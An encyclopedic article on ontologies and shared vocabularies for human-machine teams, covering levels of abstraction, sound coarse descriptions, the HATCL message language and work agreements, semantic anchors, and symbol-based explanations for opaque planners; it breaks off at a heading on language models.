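# Ontologies and shared vocabularies for human-machine teams

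## What an ontology is, and why people and machines describe a task at different levels

Human-machine teaming is the study of how people and autonomous systems, such as drones, robots and software agents, can work on a task together. One of its long-standing problems is vocabulary, because people direct work in terms of goals, places and plans, while the machines run on coordinates, numerical rewards or neural network activity. In computer science, an ontology is an explicit and usually machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Some researchers hope that a common ontology will let people direct machines in familiar terms, while others think it is the wrong tool.

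A commander at a small military base tells a surveillance drone to return to the command post. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, use this example to show why such an order is less simple than it sounds. The battery may be too low for the trip, and the commander may not know it. The way back may lead through hostile fire. An earlier order to photograph some area may still stand, leaving it unclear which task comes first. The commander can think about all of this in a few terms: the drone, the post, the enemy, the photograph and the trip home. The drone's software may contain none of them. It has a position in three coordinates, a velocity, a battery voltage, four motor speeds, a grid of pixel values from the camera, and perhaps a table that scores how desirable it is to fly over each patch of ground.

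Both describe the same flight, and both can be correct. They differ in level of abstraction, which is how much detail a description keeps. "Avoid the village" is at a higher level than a list of forbidden coordinates, even if the two rule out the same flights.

### What an ontology specifies

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means a theory of what exists. Aristotle's ontology had substance and quality among its basic categories. Computer scientists borrowed the term for an artefact that engineers build for a purpose. The definition that the field still cites, a "specification of a conceptualization", first appeared in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993). The conceptualization consists of the objects, concepts and relations that somebody presumes to exist in an area of interest. Specifying it means writing down a vocabulary for them,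 with definitions of the terms and constraints on how to combine them.

A small ontology for the surveillance drone might contain the classes Drone, Place, Command Post and Village, with Command Post and Village as kinds of Place. It would also include a relation "located at" between a Drone and a Place, and a rule that no drone can be at two places at once. A program could then reject a report that puts one drone at both the post and the village at the same time.

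Critics have objected that Gruber's definition is too broad, since it covers everything from a glossary to a theory in formal logic. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Ontology (Definition)* (2009), Gruber replied that a database with a single table and a single column is still a relational database, and that an ontology is an engineering tool, to be defined by its use. The reply is fair, but it means that knowing a team "shares an ontology" is of little use without knowing which sort. Current usage tends towards the stricter end. Beverley and Tolk (2025), in *Ontology Enabled Hybrid Modeling and Simulation*, define ontologies as controlled vocabularies together with the logical relationships among the things they represent. They describe building ontologies in layers. A top-level ontology defines very general categories such as object, process and role, mid-level ontologies add patterns that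 recur across fields, and domain ontologies add specialist terms. The layers help when two groups use one word differently. Beverley and Tolk's example is "target", which one domain ontology may restrict to things with material parts while another does not. If both extend the same upper layers, engineers can record the difference explicitly.

In Gruber's account, a program can support an ontology without using the ontology's terms internally, which is important for human-machine teams. Only the program's inputs and outputs have to be consistent with the ontology's definitions. A drone can therefore accept the order "return to the command post" and later transmit "arrived" even though its software represents the command post only as a stored pair of numbers.

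An ontology defines what people can say to the machine, but not how the words connect to the machine's workings. Connecting a symbol to the perceptions, states or actions it stands for is called symbol grounding. Stored coordinates may be enough to ground "command post". "Suspicious vehicle" is much harder to ground if the drone recognises vehicles with a neural network. Such networks typically use distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units encodes a thing and no single unit stands for it, so there is no obvious variable to attach the phrase to. In 2019, Van Diggelen and colleagues regarded the mapping from symbols to distributed representations as an open question.

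### Why people describe tasks coarsely

People can attend to only a few things at once, and most details are irrelevant to their purposes. Both facts shape ordinary language. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that everyday categories are fine enough to let a person predict a lot about a thing from its name, but coarse enough to leave out differences that do not matter at the moment. They called this level of detail the basic level. For example, "chair" is a basic-level category, while "furniture" is broader and "kitchen chair" is narrower.

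In one of their experiments, students wrote names under pictures of objects. The researchers varied the packets of pictures so that "tool" was enough to distinguish a hammer from the other objects for some students, while others needed "claw hammer". This made almost no difference to the names students wrote. Of about 540 names in each of the three conditions, 532, 533 and 530 were basic-level names. The researchers also checked that other students from the same population knew the broader and narrower names.

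Rosch and colleagues also found that the basic level is the most inclusive one at which people use similar movements for all the members of a category. People sit down on most chairs similarly, but no one movement applies to furniture in general. This suggests that human categories depend partly on human bodies. Designers of a quadcopter don't have this reason to group chairs together, because a quadcopter doesn't sit. The basic level also depends on more than the objects themselves. For living things, the students' basic level was tree, fish and bird, one step coarser than the maple, trout and sparrow that the researchers had expected from earlier work on plant names.

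Rosch's levels run from a kind to a broader kind. In technical work, people also move between levels that run from what a thing is made of to what it is for. Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, identified these levels in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), using records of what people said aloud while they maintained computers and controlled process plants. These people relied on mental models, which are working pictures of how a task, a machine or a teammate behaves, and they modeled the same system at several levels. Rasmussen distinguished five levels, which the right-hand column below applies to the drone.

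| Level | What it describes | For the surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keeping watch over the base |
| Abstract function | Flows of energy, mass and information | The energy left against the energy needed; images reaching the commander |
| Generalised function | Standard functions, whatever the equipment | Propulsion, navigation, altitude control |
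| Physical function | Electrical, chemical and mechanical processes | Current through the motors, discharge of the battery |
| Physical form | Shape, material, location | Airframe, rotors, where the camera sits |

Moving up this ladder removes information about the parts, but Rasmussen observed that it also adds information about why the levels below are arranged as they are. Those reasons come from the system's purpose, such as guarding a base, which can't be learned by inspecting the drone's rotors.

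*Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes control rooms with thousands of indicators and hundreds of alarms, far more than anyone can consider during a disturbance. Operators cope by moving the problem to a higher, less detailed level, choosing an intention there, and only then planning the detailed acts. The commander's order is this sort of intention, but a machine now plans the detailed acts.

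People in one team can also describe a task at different levels. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006), in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, found that managers worked mostly at the two levels nearest to purpose, and operational staff at the two physical ones. A commander and the technician who services the drone may therefore also need a way to translate between their descriptions.

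The evidence so far concerns naming and talk. More recent experiments look at planning itself. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people first pick out a subset of the causes and effects in a situation, which they call a construal, and then plan as if nothing else existed. A good construal maximises

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

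where c is the set of cause-effect relationships a person keeps in mind, |c| is their number, π_c is the best plan one can compute from them, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works out in the real situation. VOR stands for value of representation. The paper's illustration is a living room. Someone who wants to pull the coffee table across the floor, and who ignores the couch, will compute a perfectly good plan and then back into the couch. The construal was cheap, and it cost something in use.

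To test the idea, Ho and colleagues had 161 people each steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. As the model predicted, people noticed the obstacles that were worth planning around and were much less aware of the rest. To check whether people had simply noticed whatever lay close to their path, the researchers built further mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered a great deal to the choice of route. The model predicted people's memory of obstacles in these mazes too. It still did so after the researchers accounted for two control groups, one that had looked at the same patterns without planning and one that had followed a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route.

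These mazes are small and fully visible, unlike a military operation. The paper also doesn't explain how people find a good construal. The researchers computed the ideal one by trying every subset of obstacles, 128 of them for seven obstacles, which nobody does in their head. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that needs less computation. In its model, a person starts simulating the plan at once, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object to the representation only when it is in the way. The model encodes a small share of the objects and still makes useful predictions. If people work like this, a commander's picture of the task depends on which plan the commander is considering and will change as the plan does.

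### Why machines describe them in other terms

A machine's terms depend on how it is built. Its sensors determine its inputs, such as satellite positions, accelerations, voltages and pixels. Its action space, the set of commands its controller can issue, determines its outputs, which on a drone may be motor speeds or the coordinates of the next waypoint. The processing between inputs and outputs uses a concept like "village" only if a programmer puts it there or training produces it.

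Many learning systems use a formal description called a Markov decision process. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and the reward to expect from that action. The system is trained to collect as much reward as possible. This favours distinctions that help to predict or obtain reward, whether or not any language has a word for them. If the reward counts minutes of clear video, a network may come to respond strongly to a mixture of sun angle, altitude and vibration that no pilot has named. It may also ignore the difference between a village and an industrial estate if the two give equally good footage.

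Machines can also describe a task above the level of motor control. The simulated drones that van Diggelen and colleagues worked with had software modules for waypoint navigation, path planning, object detection and threat identification, and a waypoint is much coarser than a motor speed. The researchers claim that human interfaces in general work at a higher level than a machine's control logic. Putting a language model in front of the controller lets a drone accept a wider range of orders, but some component still has to turn the words into motor commands.

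### When a coarse description gives the right predictions

A commander does not need most of the drone's variables, as long as the coarse terms are still enough to predict what the drone will do. This condition can be stated exactly.

Let S be the set of detailed states, each of which fixes the drone's position, its charge, the wind and so on. An abstraction map φ sends every detailed state s to a single coarse state φ(s), and usually sends very many detailed states to the same one. Let F be what really happens over one step, so that F(s) is the detailed state that follows s. Let G be the prediction at the coarse level, which takes a coarse state and returns the next coarse state. The abstraction is sound for a task if

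φ(F(s)) = G(φ(s)) for every detailed state s that can come up in the task.

On the left, the drone acts and we then describe the result coarsely. On the right, we describe the situation coarsely first and then predict the result from that description. Soundness means that the two results always match. A translation between levels that meets this standard is faithful, in that it gives correct predictions about what the machine will do.

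Not every abstraction map allows such a G. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026), a paper on physical systems that serve as computers, proves that G exists, and that only one G will do, if detailed states with the same label always lead to detailed states with the same label:

if φ(s) = φ(s′), then φ(F(s)) = φ(F(s′)).

To prove this, we define G for a coarse label by taking any detailed state with that label, running it for one step and reading off the new label. The condition guarantees that the choice of state makes no difference. Conversely, if G exists, the condition must hold, because two states with the same label get the same prediction. Checking one step is enough. Since φ(F(F(s))) = G(φ(F(s))) = G(G(φ(s))), the agreement extends to two steps and then to any number, as long as the drone stays within the states the task covers. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026)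 gives a much more general version of this result.

The condition can fail even with ordinary vocabulary. Suppose the commander's display shows "battery fine" whenever the charge is above 25%. Two drones are each 6 kilometres from base with 30% left, enough for ten minutes in the air, and both fly at 15 metres per second relative to the air. The first is in calm air, so it reaches base in 400 seconds with more than three minutes of flight time left. The second faces a headwind of 8 metres per second, so it covers only 7 metres of ground each second. It would need over fourteen minutes to reach base, so it comes down 1.8 kilometres short.

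Let F be the completed order to fly home. Then φ(calm) and φ(headwind) are both "battery fine", but φ(F(calm)) is "home" and φ(F(headwind)) is "down short of base". G("battery fine") would therefore have to equal both outcomes. Better forecasting at the coarse level cannot fix this, because φ merges two situations that must be kept apart for this task.

One remedy is to enlarge the vocabulary. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that this can always achieve soundness, but it requires a larger number of coarse states. Here the display could include the wind and show "battery fine, calm" or "battery fine, headwind". But distance matters too, since the drone in the headwind would get home from 3 kilometres out, and each added variable multiplies the number of labels. In this case it is better to redefine the labels, so that "enough charge to get home" applies when ground speed times remaining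 flight time exceeds the distance to base. The commander still has only two labels, and they predict correctly as long as the wind holds steady. The drone's software has to do more work to produce them, using variables the commander never sees.

People can fall into the battery trap even without a badly chosen display. Rasmussen and Lind noticed that operators pick one or two convenient readings as signs of a plant's condition. This works well in familiar conditions but can be disastrous when a fault changes how the plant behaves. Rasmussen quotes testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One of them had seen a high water level on a gauge and concluded that the system held too much water, as the emergency procedures would have had him do. That inference was sound for the accidents the designers had anticipated, but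 in this one the reactor was losing coolant despite the high reading.

Real wind is gusty, so a realistic version of the condition has to use probabilities. The classical version, called lumpability, requires any two detailed states with the same label to have the same total probability of moving into each coarse state. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out a theorem of Kemeny and Snell which shows that, if this condition holds, the current label is enough to predict the next one as well as the coarse level allows. If it fails, knowing the earlier history improves the prediction for at least some starting conditions, so someone watching such a display would have good reason to ask how the drone got to where it is.

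Orders involve actions, which can also be grouped. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) applies the condition to pairs of a state and an action. Two pairs may share a label if they bring the same reward and the same probability of landing in each coarse state. For example, "turn left" for a drone facing north and "turn right" for one facing south can both count as "head west".

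Perfect agreement between the two routes is rare outside mathematics. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, treat approximation as the normal case in science. The ideal gas law is somewhat inaccurate for every real gas but still extremely useful. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures the gap between the two routes as an abstraction error, which is zero when the abstraction is consistent. How much error a team can accept depends on how serious a mistake would be. Ho's construals involve the same trade-off, since people accept a plan that sometimes makes them bump into the couch if it saves enough thought. But the guarantee that one step is enough does not hold when there are small errors, which can add up over a long mission.

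Rasmussen's observation about purpose shows a limit of this picture, because an abstraction map can only discard or regroup what the detailed state already contains. If that state includes coordinates, charge and wind but not the mission, no φ will yield "the drone is guarding the convoy", so somebody has to supply such terms from outside.

### One order, many behaviours

Translating downwards is difficult for a different reason. Because φ maps many detailed states to one coarse state, it has no unique inverse, and an order given in coarse terms fits many detailed behaviours. If the drone is on a grid, ten squares east and ten squares north of the post, and can move only west or south, it has 184,756 shortest routes home, even before considering speed, altitude or detours. All of these routes count as "return to the command post", including those that cross the village.

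This is harmless when the differences do not matter. Beckers and colleagues use a climate model in which many detailed wind patterns over the Pacific correspond to a single coarse wind state, which affects whether an El Niño occurs. For the coarse model to make causal sense, setting the coarse wind state must have one well-defined effect, whichever detailed pattern produces it. An order should meet the same test. If every route ends with the drone safely at the post and nothing else is at stake, the commander can leave the choice to the drone's planner. If some routes lead through hostile fire, "return to the command post" covers several different interventions, and the commander has not specified which one to carry out.

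This problem arises in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a coarse plan directs detailed controllers. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) write that the main question in their field is still which sequence of detailed actions an abstract action should correspond to. They allow a coarse plan to include a move from one region to another only if some detailed controller can reach the second region with high probability and in few steps from any point where the machine might enter the first. The probability of success often depends on where the machine entered, so they have the coarse model also track the previous region. They prove that, under these conditions, a coarse plan translates into detailed behaviour that is close to optimal.

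But "optimal" here means optimal for a given reward, and the method cannot revise the regions it is given. A person still has to decide what the reward should count and where to draw the boundaries between regions. For the drone, that includes deciding how many minutes of delay avoiding the village is worth, and whether the outstanding photograph justifies some risk to the battery. The answers depend on the commander's purposes, and the order doesn't address either question.

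Inferring a purpose from behaviour is no easier. Rasmussen writes that one purpose can be realised by many physical systems, and that one system can serve many purposes. A drone that circles over a field may be watching it, waiting for an order or flying with a faulty compass.

### Five views on what to do

Researchers disagree about how to deal with this difference in level. Some would design a formal language in advance for people and machines to communicate in, as van Diggelen and colleagues do with HATCL, a message language for human-machine teams. Others would train machines on human concepts, so that a concept such as "village" is one of the quantities the machine computes with. A third approach is to teach people concepts that a machine has formed and that human vocabulary lacks. Another group would have people and machines work out their terms during the task, building common ground,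 which is the knowledge and assumptions they share. The most sceptical would do without a common ontology because they think a team can coordinate well enough if each member keeps its own.

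## The case for a formal language designed in advance

An order in ordinary words leaves a lot open. "Stay clear of the village" doesn't specify how far away the drone must stay, how long the order lasts, or whether it still applies when the battery is nearly empty. Two soldiers can settle these questions by asking each other or relying on shared training. Conventional drone software can only apply answers that somebody has already supplied. Supporters of a formal language want designers to supply them before the mission by defining the terms, the relations between them and the form an order may take. Anyone can then look up what a prohibition requires of the drone. A program can check the orders for contradictions before takeoff, and another team can reuse the definitions with a different drone.

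Mature tools exist for finding contradictions in an ontology. Beverley and Tolk explain that engineers can write an ontology in OWL 2, a standard ontology language, and run a reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from it. OWL 2 is decidable, which means that some procedure always finishes and correctly reports whether a set of statements can all be true together. Suppose a base's ontology has a rule that no place is both a restricted area and a surveillance area, and lists a village as restricted. If a second officer lists the village as a surveillance area, the reasoner reports the contradiction before any drone flies. The reasoner checks only whether the statements are consistent, so it can't detect that both officers have put the village on the wrong side of the river.

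Designers also need a way to decide what the ontology should include. Beverley and Tolk recommend writing competency questions, in ordinary language, that the finished ontology must be able to answer. One of their examples, for a logistics simulation, is which delivery routes remain valid after a distribution centre stops working. For the base, a competency question might be "Which drones may fly over the village tonight?" An ontology that doesn't include times of day can't answer this question, and the designers learn this while the gap is still easy to fix.

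### SAIL and HATCL

Van Diggelen and colleagues designed SAIL, the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer, as an addition to existing machines. A drone, for example, keeps its existing software, and SAIL surrounds it with modules that handle teamwork. One module might turn "secure the area" into commands that the drone's task software can process. Another decides whether a piece of news is worth interrupting a busy commander for. SAIL does not constrain how any component works internally, so developers can add it late, even to a machine already in service. The components must, however, share HATCL, the Human-Agent Teaming Communication Language, because all their messages are in it.

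The researchers set four requirements for HATCL. First, it must capture the different levels of abstraction at which people and machines process a domain. People make sense of an agent by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, so HATCL needs those terms. It also needs terms for actions and rewards, for machines that choose actions to maximise expected reward. Second, it must carry "soft directives", orders that the receiver may question or decline, as a drone with a low battery should. Third, it must let people state work agreements unambiguously. Fourth, it must allow symbol grounding in machines of different designs, since a rule-based program and a deep network need different ways to link the same word to what it refers to.

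Soft directives are the least settled of these. In most software, a component simply executes the calls it receives from other components. An order to a teammate works differently, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that it is still hard to define exactly what a soft directive means.

Each HATCL message has nine fields. Most, such as the sender, the receiver and the message number, are for routing. The meaning comes from the content, the ontology used to interpret it, and the message type. There are ten message types, which record what the sender is doing, such as asking, telling, ordering or agreeing. The examples in the table are illustrative.

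| Message type | Purpose | Example for the surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give information | There is a vehicle at the north gate |
| Query | Ask for information | How much charge is left? |
| Subscribe | Ask for updates on a topic | Report every vehicle near the gate |
| Request | Ask for a task | Return to the command post |
| Propose | Offer a work agreement | Do not fly above the village |
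| Accept, Reject | Answer a proposal | Rejected: the only way home crosses the village |
| Understood, Not understood | Answer an Inform message | Not understood: no place named "old mill" |
| Cancel | End a work agreement | The village rule no longer applies |

HATCL uses two ontologies. The general one contains terms that any team needs, such as Actor, Plan, Goal and Action. The domain ontology adds the actors, tasks and plans specific to one setting. A navy that wanted to use HATCL to hunt sea mines, another scenario the researchers consider, could write a new domain ontology and keep the general one and all ten message types.

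### Work agreements

Much of HATCL concerns work agreements, in which one team member accepts an explicit obligation or prohibition from another. One published example forbids a particular drone to fly above the village. Another obliges a ground robot to notify a human worker when it detects a potentially hostile target. Formally, an agreement has a debtor, a creditor, something the debtor owes the creditor, and a condition that activates the agreement. In the second example, the robot is the debtor, the worker is the creditor, and detecting the target activates the agreement, so that the robot owes the worker a notification.

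An agreement begins as a proposal that the debtor can accept or reject. Once accepted, it stays dormant until its condition holds. The agreement is then satisfied if the debtor delivers before the deadline and violated otherwise. The parties can normally cancel it. These rules give "the drone broke its orders" a definite meaning, so a commander can check the claim against the message log after the mission.

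The same notation works on very different timescales, from the current plan to rules of engagement and even military doctrine that lasts as long as the system does. It is based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so a program can check whether agreements conflict. Suppose one agreement obliges the drone to photograph the village square from directly overhead, while another forbids it to fly above the village. The drone can't satisfy both, but a program will find the conflict only if the ontology includes the fact that photographing a place from directly overhead involves flying above it.

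Accepting a work agreement is voluntary, which is useful when a drone's battery is flat and it needs to decline a task. This makes work agreements less suitable for rules of engagement, which commanders do not want to be optional. Van Diggelen and colleagues let an engineer configure fixed agreements in advance, and they also allow policies, which bind a whole group of actors much as a law does. A lawyer or an officer can then inspect a written record of which orders the drone may decline and which it must follow.

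### Semantic anchors

None of this affects the drone until something connects the terms to its controls. SAIL does this with semantic anchors, which are pieces of software inside the machine that link HATCL terms to its own variables. Van Diggelen and colleagues work through two examples.

In the simpler example, a machine runs a program that repeats three steps forever: turn left, turn right, move straight. A human teammate wants to prohibit left turns, but the program has no way to represent permissions. The developer therefore edits the code so that the machine turns left only if a variable called tl_permitted is true. An anchor sets this variable to false whenever a HATCL message prohibits left turns.

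This anchor is exact, since the term and the variable mean the same thing, but it probably changes the machine's behavior more than the teammate intended. In the original program, the left and right turns cancel out, and the machine travels forward. Without the left turns, it turns right before every stretch, and if its turns are right angles, it drives in a square. The example also casts some doubt on SAIL's premise that developers can add teamwork without changing the machine's internal capabilities, because the developer first had to rewrite part of the control program.

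In the other example, the machine has no such flag. It decides where to move using a map that scores how desirable each position is, and the anchor gives a low score to the coordinates on the machine's left. This is a real translation between levels of abstraction, and more can go wrong with it. "Left" depends on which way the machine is facing, so each time the machine turns, the anchor has to restore the scores it lowered and lower the ones now on the left. A low score also only discourages the machine from moving to a position and doesn't prevent it.

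Raising the cost of a route discourages a planner from choosing it but does not forbid it. Suppose a drone's planner picks the route with the lowest total cost, and crossing an ordinary map cell costs 1. An anchor implements "do not fly above the village" by raising the cost of each village cell to 5. The direct route home crosses 6 ordinary cells and 4 village cells, for a total cost of 26. The detour crosses 30 ordinary cells, for a total cost of 30, so the planner chooses the route above the village.

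Direct route: 6 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 26

Detour: 30 × 1 = 30

The drone flies over the village. The prohibition has failed, even though the planner worked perfectly and the anchor ran as its developer wrote it. If each village cell has weight v, the drone takes the detour only when 6 + 4v > 30, so v must exceed 6.

Setting v to 7 fixes this flight, but not the next one. Suppose another route clips the corner of the village, with 9 ordinary cells and 1 village cell. At v = 7 it costs 16, far less than the detour, and v would have to exceed 21 to rule it out. In general, if a route has k ordinary cells and n village cells, and the cheapest route that avoids the village costs D, the prohibition holds against that route only if

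v > (D − k) / n.

The right-hand side depends on where the drone is and where it is going, so a developer can't choose v once by looking at a typical trip. It is safer to delete the village cells from the planner's map, so that no route can include them, however long the detour. If there is no way around, the planner finds no route, and the drone has to report this to the commander, who can decide whether to lift the prohibition. HATCL has messages for this exchange, which a planner that only compares costs would never prompt.

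With v = 5 the translation is not faithful, because "prohibited" falsely predicts what the drone will do. A reasoner checking the HATCL side would not detect this error, because the agreements are consistent with each other and the error is in the anchor. A formal language's guarantees therefore don't cover the anchors, and developers have to test each anchor on the machine it belongs to.

The published evidence for SAIL doesn't include tests of this kind. The prototype was a demonstration in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a virtual military compound, potential threats and a swarm of surveillance drones. The commander communicated with an on-screen avatar by speech, typed messages and touch. The screens stayed almost empty until the drones found something suspicious, and then their camera feeds opened so that the commander could help classify it. The demonstration shows that the parts can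 work together. Van Diggelen and colleagues didn't measure whether commanders gave better orders or caught more threats than they would have with another interface, and they left methods of validation to future work.

### Plays, swarms and controlled English

The US Army needs two people to operate one drone, one for the aircraft and one for its sensors, and would like one or two soldiers to direct a whole team. In *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration*, Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues borrow a solution from American football. A soldier calls a play, which defines what each team member, human or machine, must do. In a search-and-rescue play, one drone relays communications, another searches and a third lifts the equipment. Because the ontology links plays to roles and roles to capabilities, a reasoner can infer which available aircraft could fill each role.

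Explicit definitions also make mistakes easier to find. Kasmier and colleagues define a play as a plan for a competitive context, and competition as a relation between two agents whose goals interfere with each other. They also write that the ontology applies to disaster relief. But an earthquake is not an agent, so a plan for rescuing people from one is not normally a play under their definition. The ontology needs either a different definition or another class of plan. This problem would probably have gone unnoticed if "play" had remained a metaphor. The paper proposes the ontology but reports no trial of it.

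In *JSwarm*, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022) start instead from how the machine operates. In their example, a simulated dog herds simulated sheep, and attractions and repulsions determine nearly all movement. They took their grammar from Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory with only three main verbs, which correspond to "come", "go" and "do". In JSwarm, "come" expresses an attraction, "go" a repulsion, and "do" staying in place. One sample sentence directs a dog to come to a point within 30 seconds and spend 20 seconds collecting a particular sheep.

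JSwarm's sentences match the control equations so closely that translating them takes little time. Speed matters to Abbass and colleagues because a swarm may form a new plan every five seconds, and a language that needs 25 seconds to produce a sentence could not keep up. The drawback of the close match is that "Go away from the village" would mean only a repulsive force, which the model adds to the other forces on the agent, using different weights. A strong enough attraction on the far side would still pull the agent across the village, much as a low-cost route did in the cost example. The paper gives a worked herding scenario and leaves studies with people for later. *Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) supplies a general ontology of human-agent teaming and applies it to the same herding problem.

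All these languages require someone to learn a notation. Controlled natural languages avoid much of this by restricting English to sentences that a program can parse without ambiguity. *Agile development of ontologies through conversation*, by Braines, Bhattal and colleagues, describes one called ITA Controlled English. In its example, a relief worker in a flooded area needs buildings for storing supplies, and the system already holds public data on British schools. The worker reasons that a big school probably has a big hall, and types a rule that any school with more than 1,000 students is a possible staging area. The program displays its formal version of the rule, the worker confirms it, and the program reports three possible staging areas nearby.

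The worker never sees any OWL, but has read and approved the exact rule that the program will apply. The rule may be a bad one. The school data contained no elevations, so nothing stops the program from recommending a school that is under water. The English is also more restricted than it looks. The program cannot parse the worker's first attempt, "I need to identify possible staging areas", and the worker has to rephrase it as a command to create a new concept. Braines and colleagues could convert concepts and properties to OWL automatically, but found rules like the one about schools difficult to translate. Their example also involves changing the vocabulary during a task, which is closer to the view that teams should work out their terms as they go.

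Similar efforts include *Ontology Design for Task Allocation and Management in Urban Search*, which gives firefighters and robots a common vocabulary, and an information model by McDermott and Folds for expressing a commander's intent and rules of engagement. McDermott and Folds demonstrated their model on simulated mine countermeasures, according to Lawless, Sofge and Lofaro (2023) in *Interdisciplinary approaches*, a collection of papers on human-machine teams.

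With so many separate vocabularies, reuse depends on standards. Kasmier's ontology of plays extends Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a top-level ontology that is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-2. Beverley and Tolk report that more than 700 open-source ontology projects use BFO, in fields including biology, manufacturing, defence and intelligence, but this figure doesn't show how many working human-machine teams use it. Robotics has its own standard, IEEE 1872, published in 2015, which defines terms such as robot, robot group and robotic system. It builds on a different top-level ontology, SUMO, so an engineer combining a BFO-based ontology of missions with an IEEE 1872 description of a robot still has to write a mapping between them.

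### Symbols for a machine that has none

The TNO researchers raise a serious objection to their own approach. They did not know how to anchor HATCL's symbols in the distributed representations of a neural network, and they warn that this may be impossible for some representations. A team can communicate only what it can anchor, so if a drone's network has nothing to attach "village" to, the word has no effect on the drone, however carefully the ontology defines it.

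A research group at Arizona State University replies that designers can leave the network alone and build the symbols next to it. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that people need symbols to give advice and follow explanations. They take no position on whether machines need symbols for their own reasoning. They consider two alternatives. People could learn the machine's internal representations, but that would, in their view, be a poor way to design our own future. Both sides could instead exchange raw data such as images and recorded movements, but they think this would overload people in any complicated task. They conclude that the machine should have an interface made of symbols its users already understand, whatever it uses for its own computation.

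The group had already built such an interface for a planner whose workings the user can't inspect. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), users first name the concepts they think matter. The researchers then train a classifier for each concept, a program that learns from positive and negative examples to decide whether the concept is present in a given state. The classifier can take the activity of a whole network layer as input, so no single unit has to represent the concept.

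One test used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The planner jumps over the skull. Suppose the user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The program runs the user's plan in the game's simulator and finds that walking left fails at that point. It then lists every concept that is absent from the failing state, since walking left might require one of them. Next it samples nearby states in which walking left works, and crosses off any listed concept that is also absent from one of those states, since walking left works without it. What remains is the explanation, which here is that walking left requires there to be no skull on the left. If nothing remains, the program reports that the user's vocabulary is missing a concept. This check is useful because a language designed in advance will always have gaps.

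Because classifiers make mistakes, the full method lowers the probability of a concept instead of ruling it out after one observation. The classifiers averaged more than 99% accuracy in each of the three sets of tests, which also included two versions of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. The program found the correct explanation every time, although it once gave that explanation a probability of only 0.51.

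Sreedharan and colleagues then tested the explanations on people. When a plan failed because of a missing precondition, 19 of 20 participants preferred the concept-based explanation to a shorter message that only identified the failed action. In another experiment, participants played a version of *Sokoban* in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, and received an explanation whenever they broke a rule. The 23 people who got concept-based explanations finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who got saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influence an AI agent, took 134 seconds. The difference was statistically significant, but a sentence about the switch comes close to giving away the solution, whereas players who only see the switch highlighted still have to guess. All the participants were graduate students, and the games had clear-cut rules.

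The group also addressed how much detail to give. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, imagine a rover on Mars that returns to its lander before going to sample a rock. The operator wonders why it doesn't go straight to the rock. In the rover's planning model, sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and the rover has to recharge at the lander first. The operator's model leaves out some facts like this one, so it allows every plan that works and some that don't, including the direct trip.

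The rover's software doesn't know which facts the operator is missing. Four facts might be missing, so there are up to 16 possible versions of the operator's model. The software therefore considers the least detailed versions compatible with the question, and looks for the smallest set of facts that would rule out the direct trip in all of them. The researchers prove that the same explanation works for any more detailed version. Here, the 75% rule is enough, and the operator doesn't have to hear about the rover's other battery thresholds or its storage. The method assumes that the operator's model is incomplete but contains no errors. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

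This work answers about half of the TNO objection. It lets a commander learn in familiar terms what state an opaque machine is in and why one plan is worse than another. The other half is making the commander's orders change what the machine does. One could try to enforce the village prohibition by predicting the result of each action and blocking the action if a classifier detects that the drone would be above the village, but every missed detection would then be a possible violation. If the classifier is right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through 200 checks without an error is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors would probably cluster, for example over villages that look unlike those in the training images, which would leave those villages less protected.

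Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that learned groundings will be noisy and that the first list of concepts will usually be incomplete. In EXPAND, a system they describe, a person marks objects as relevant, an object detector finds them in the image, and the network uses this information in training. This guidance helps the network learn faster, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow a rule. A classifier for a concept also doesn't show whether the network itself uses that concept, which is a question for interpretability research.

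Collecting the concepts takes work too. For the two *Sokoban* variants, the researchers surveyed 13 students, who proposed 25 concepts for one and 38 for the other. The researchers then wrote scripts to generate positive and negative examples of each concept they kept. Everyday concepts take less work because object detectors for them already exist. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that specialist fields could share the work by building common databases of concepts.

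### Language models as builders and translators

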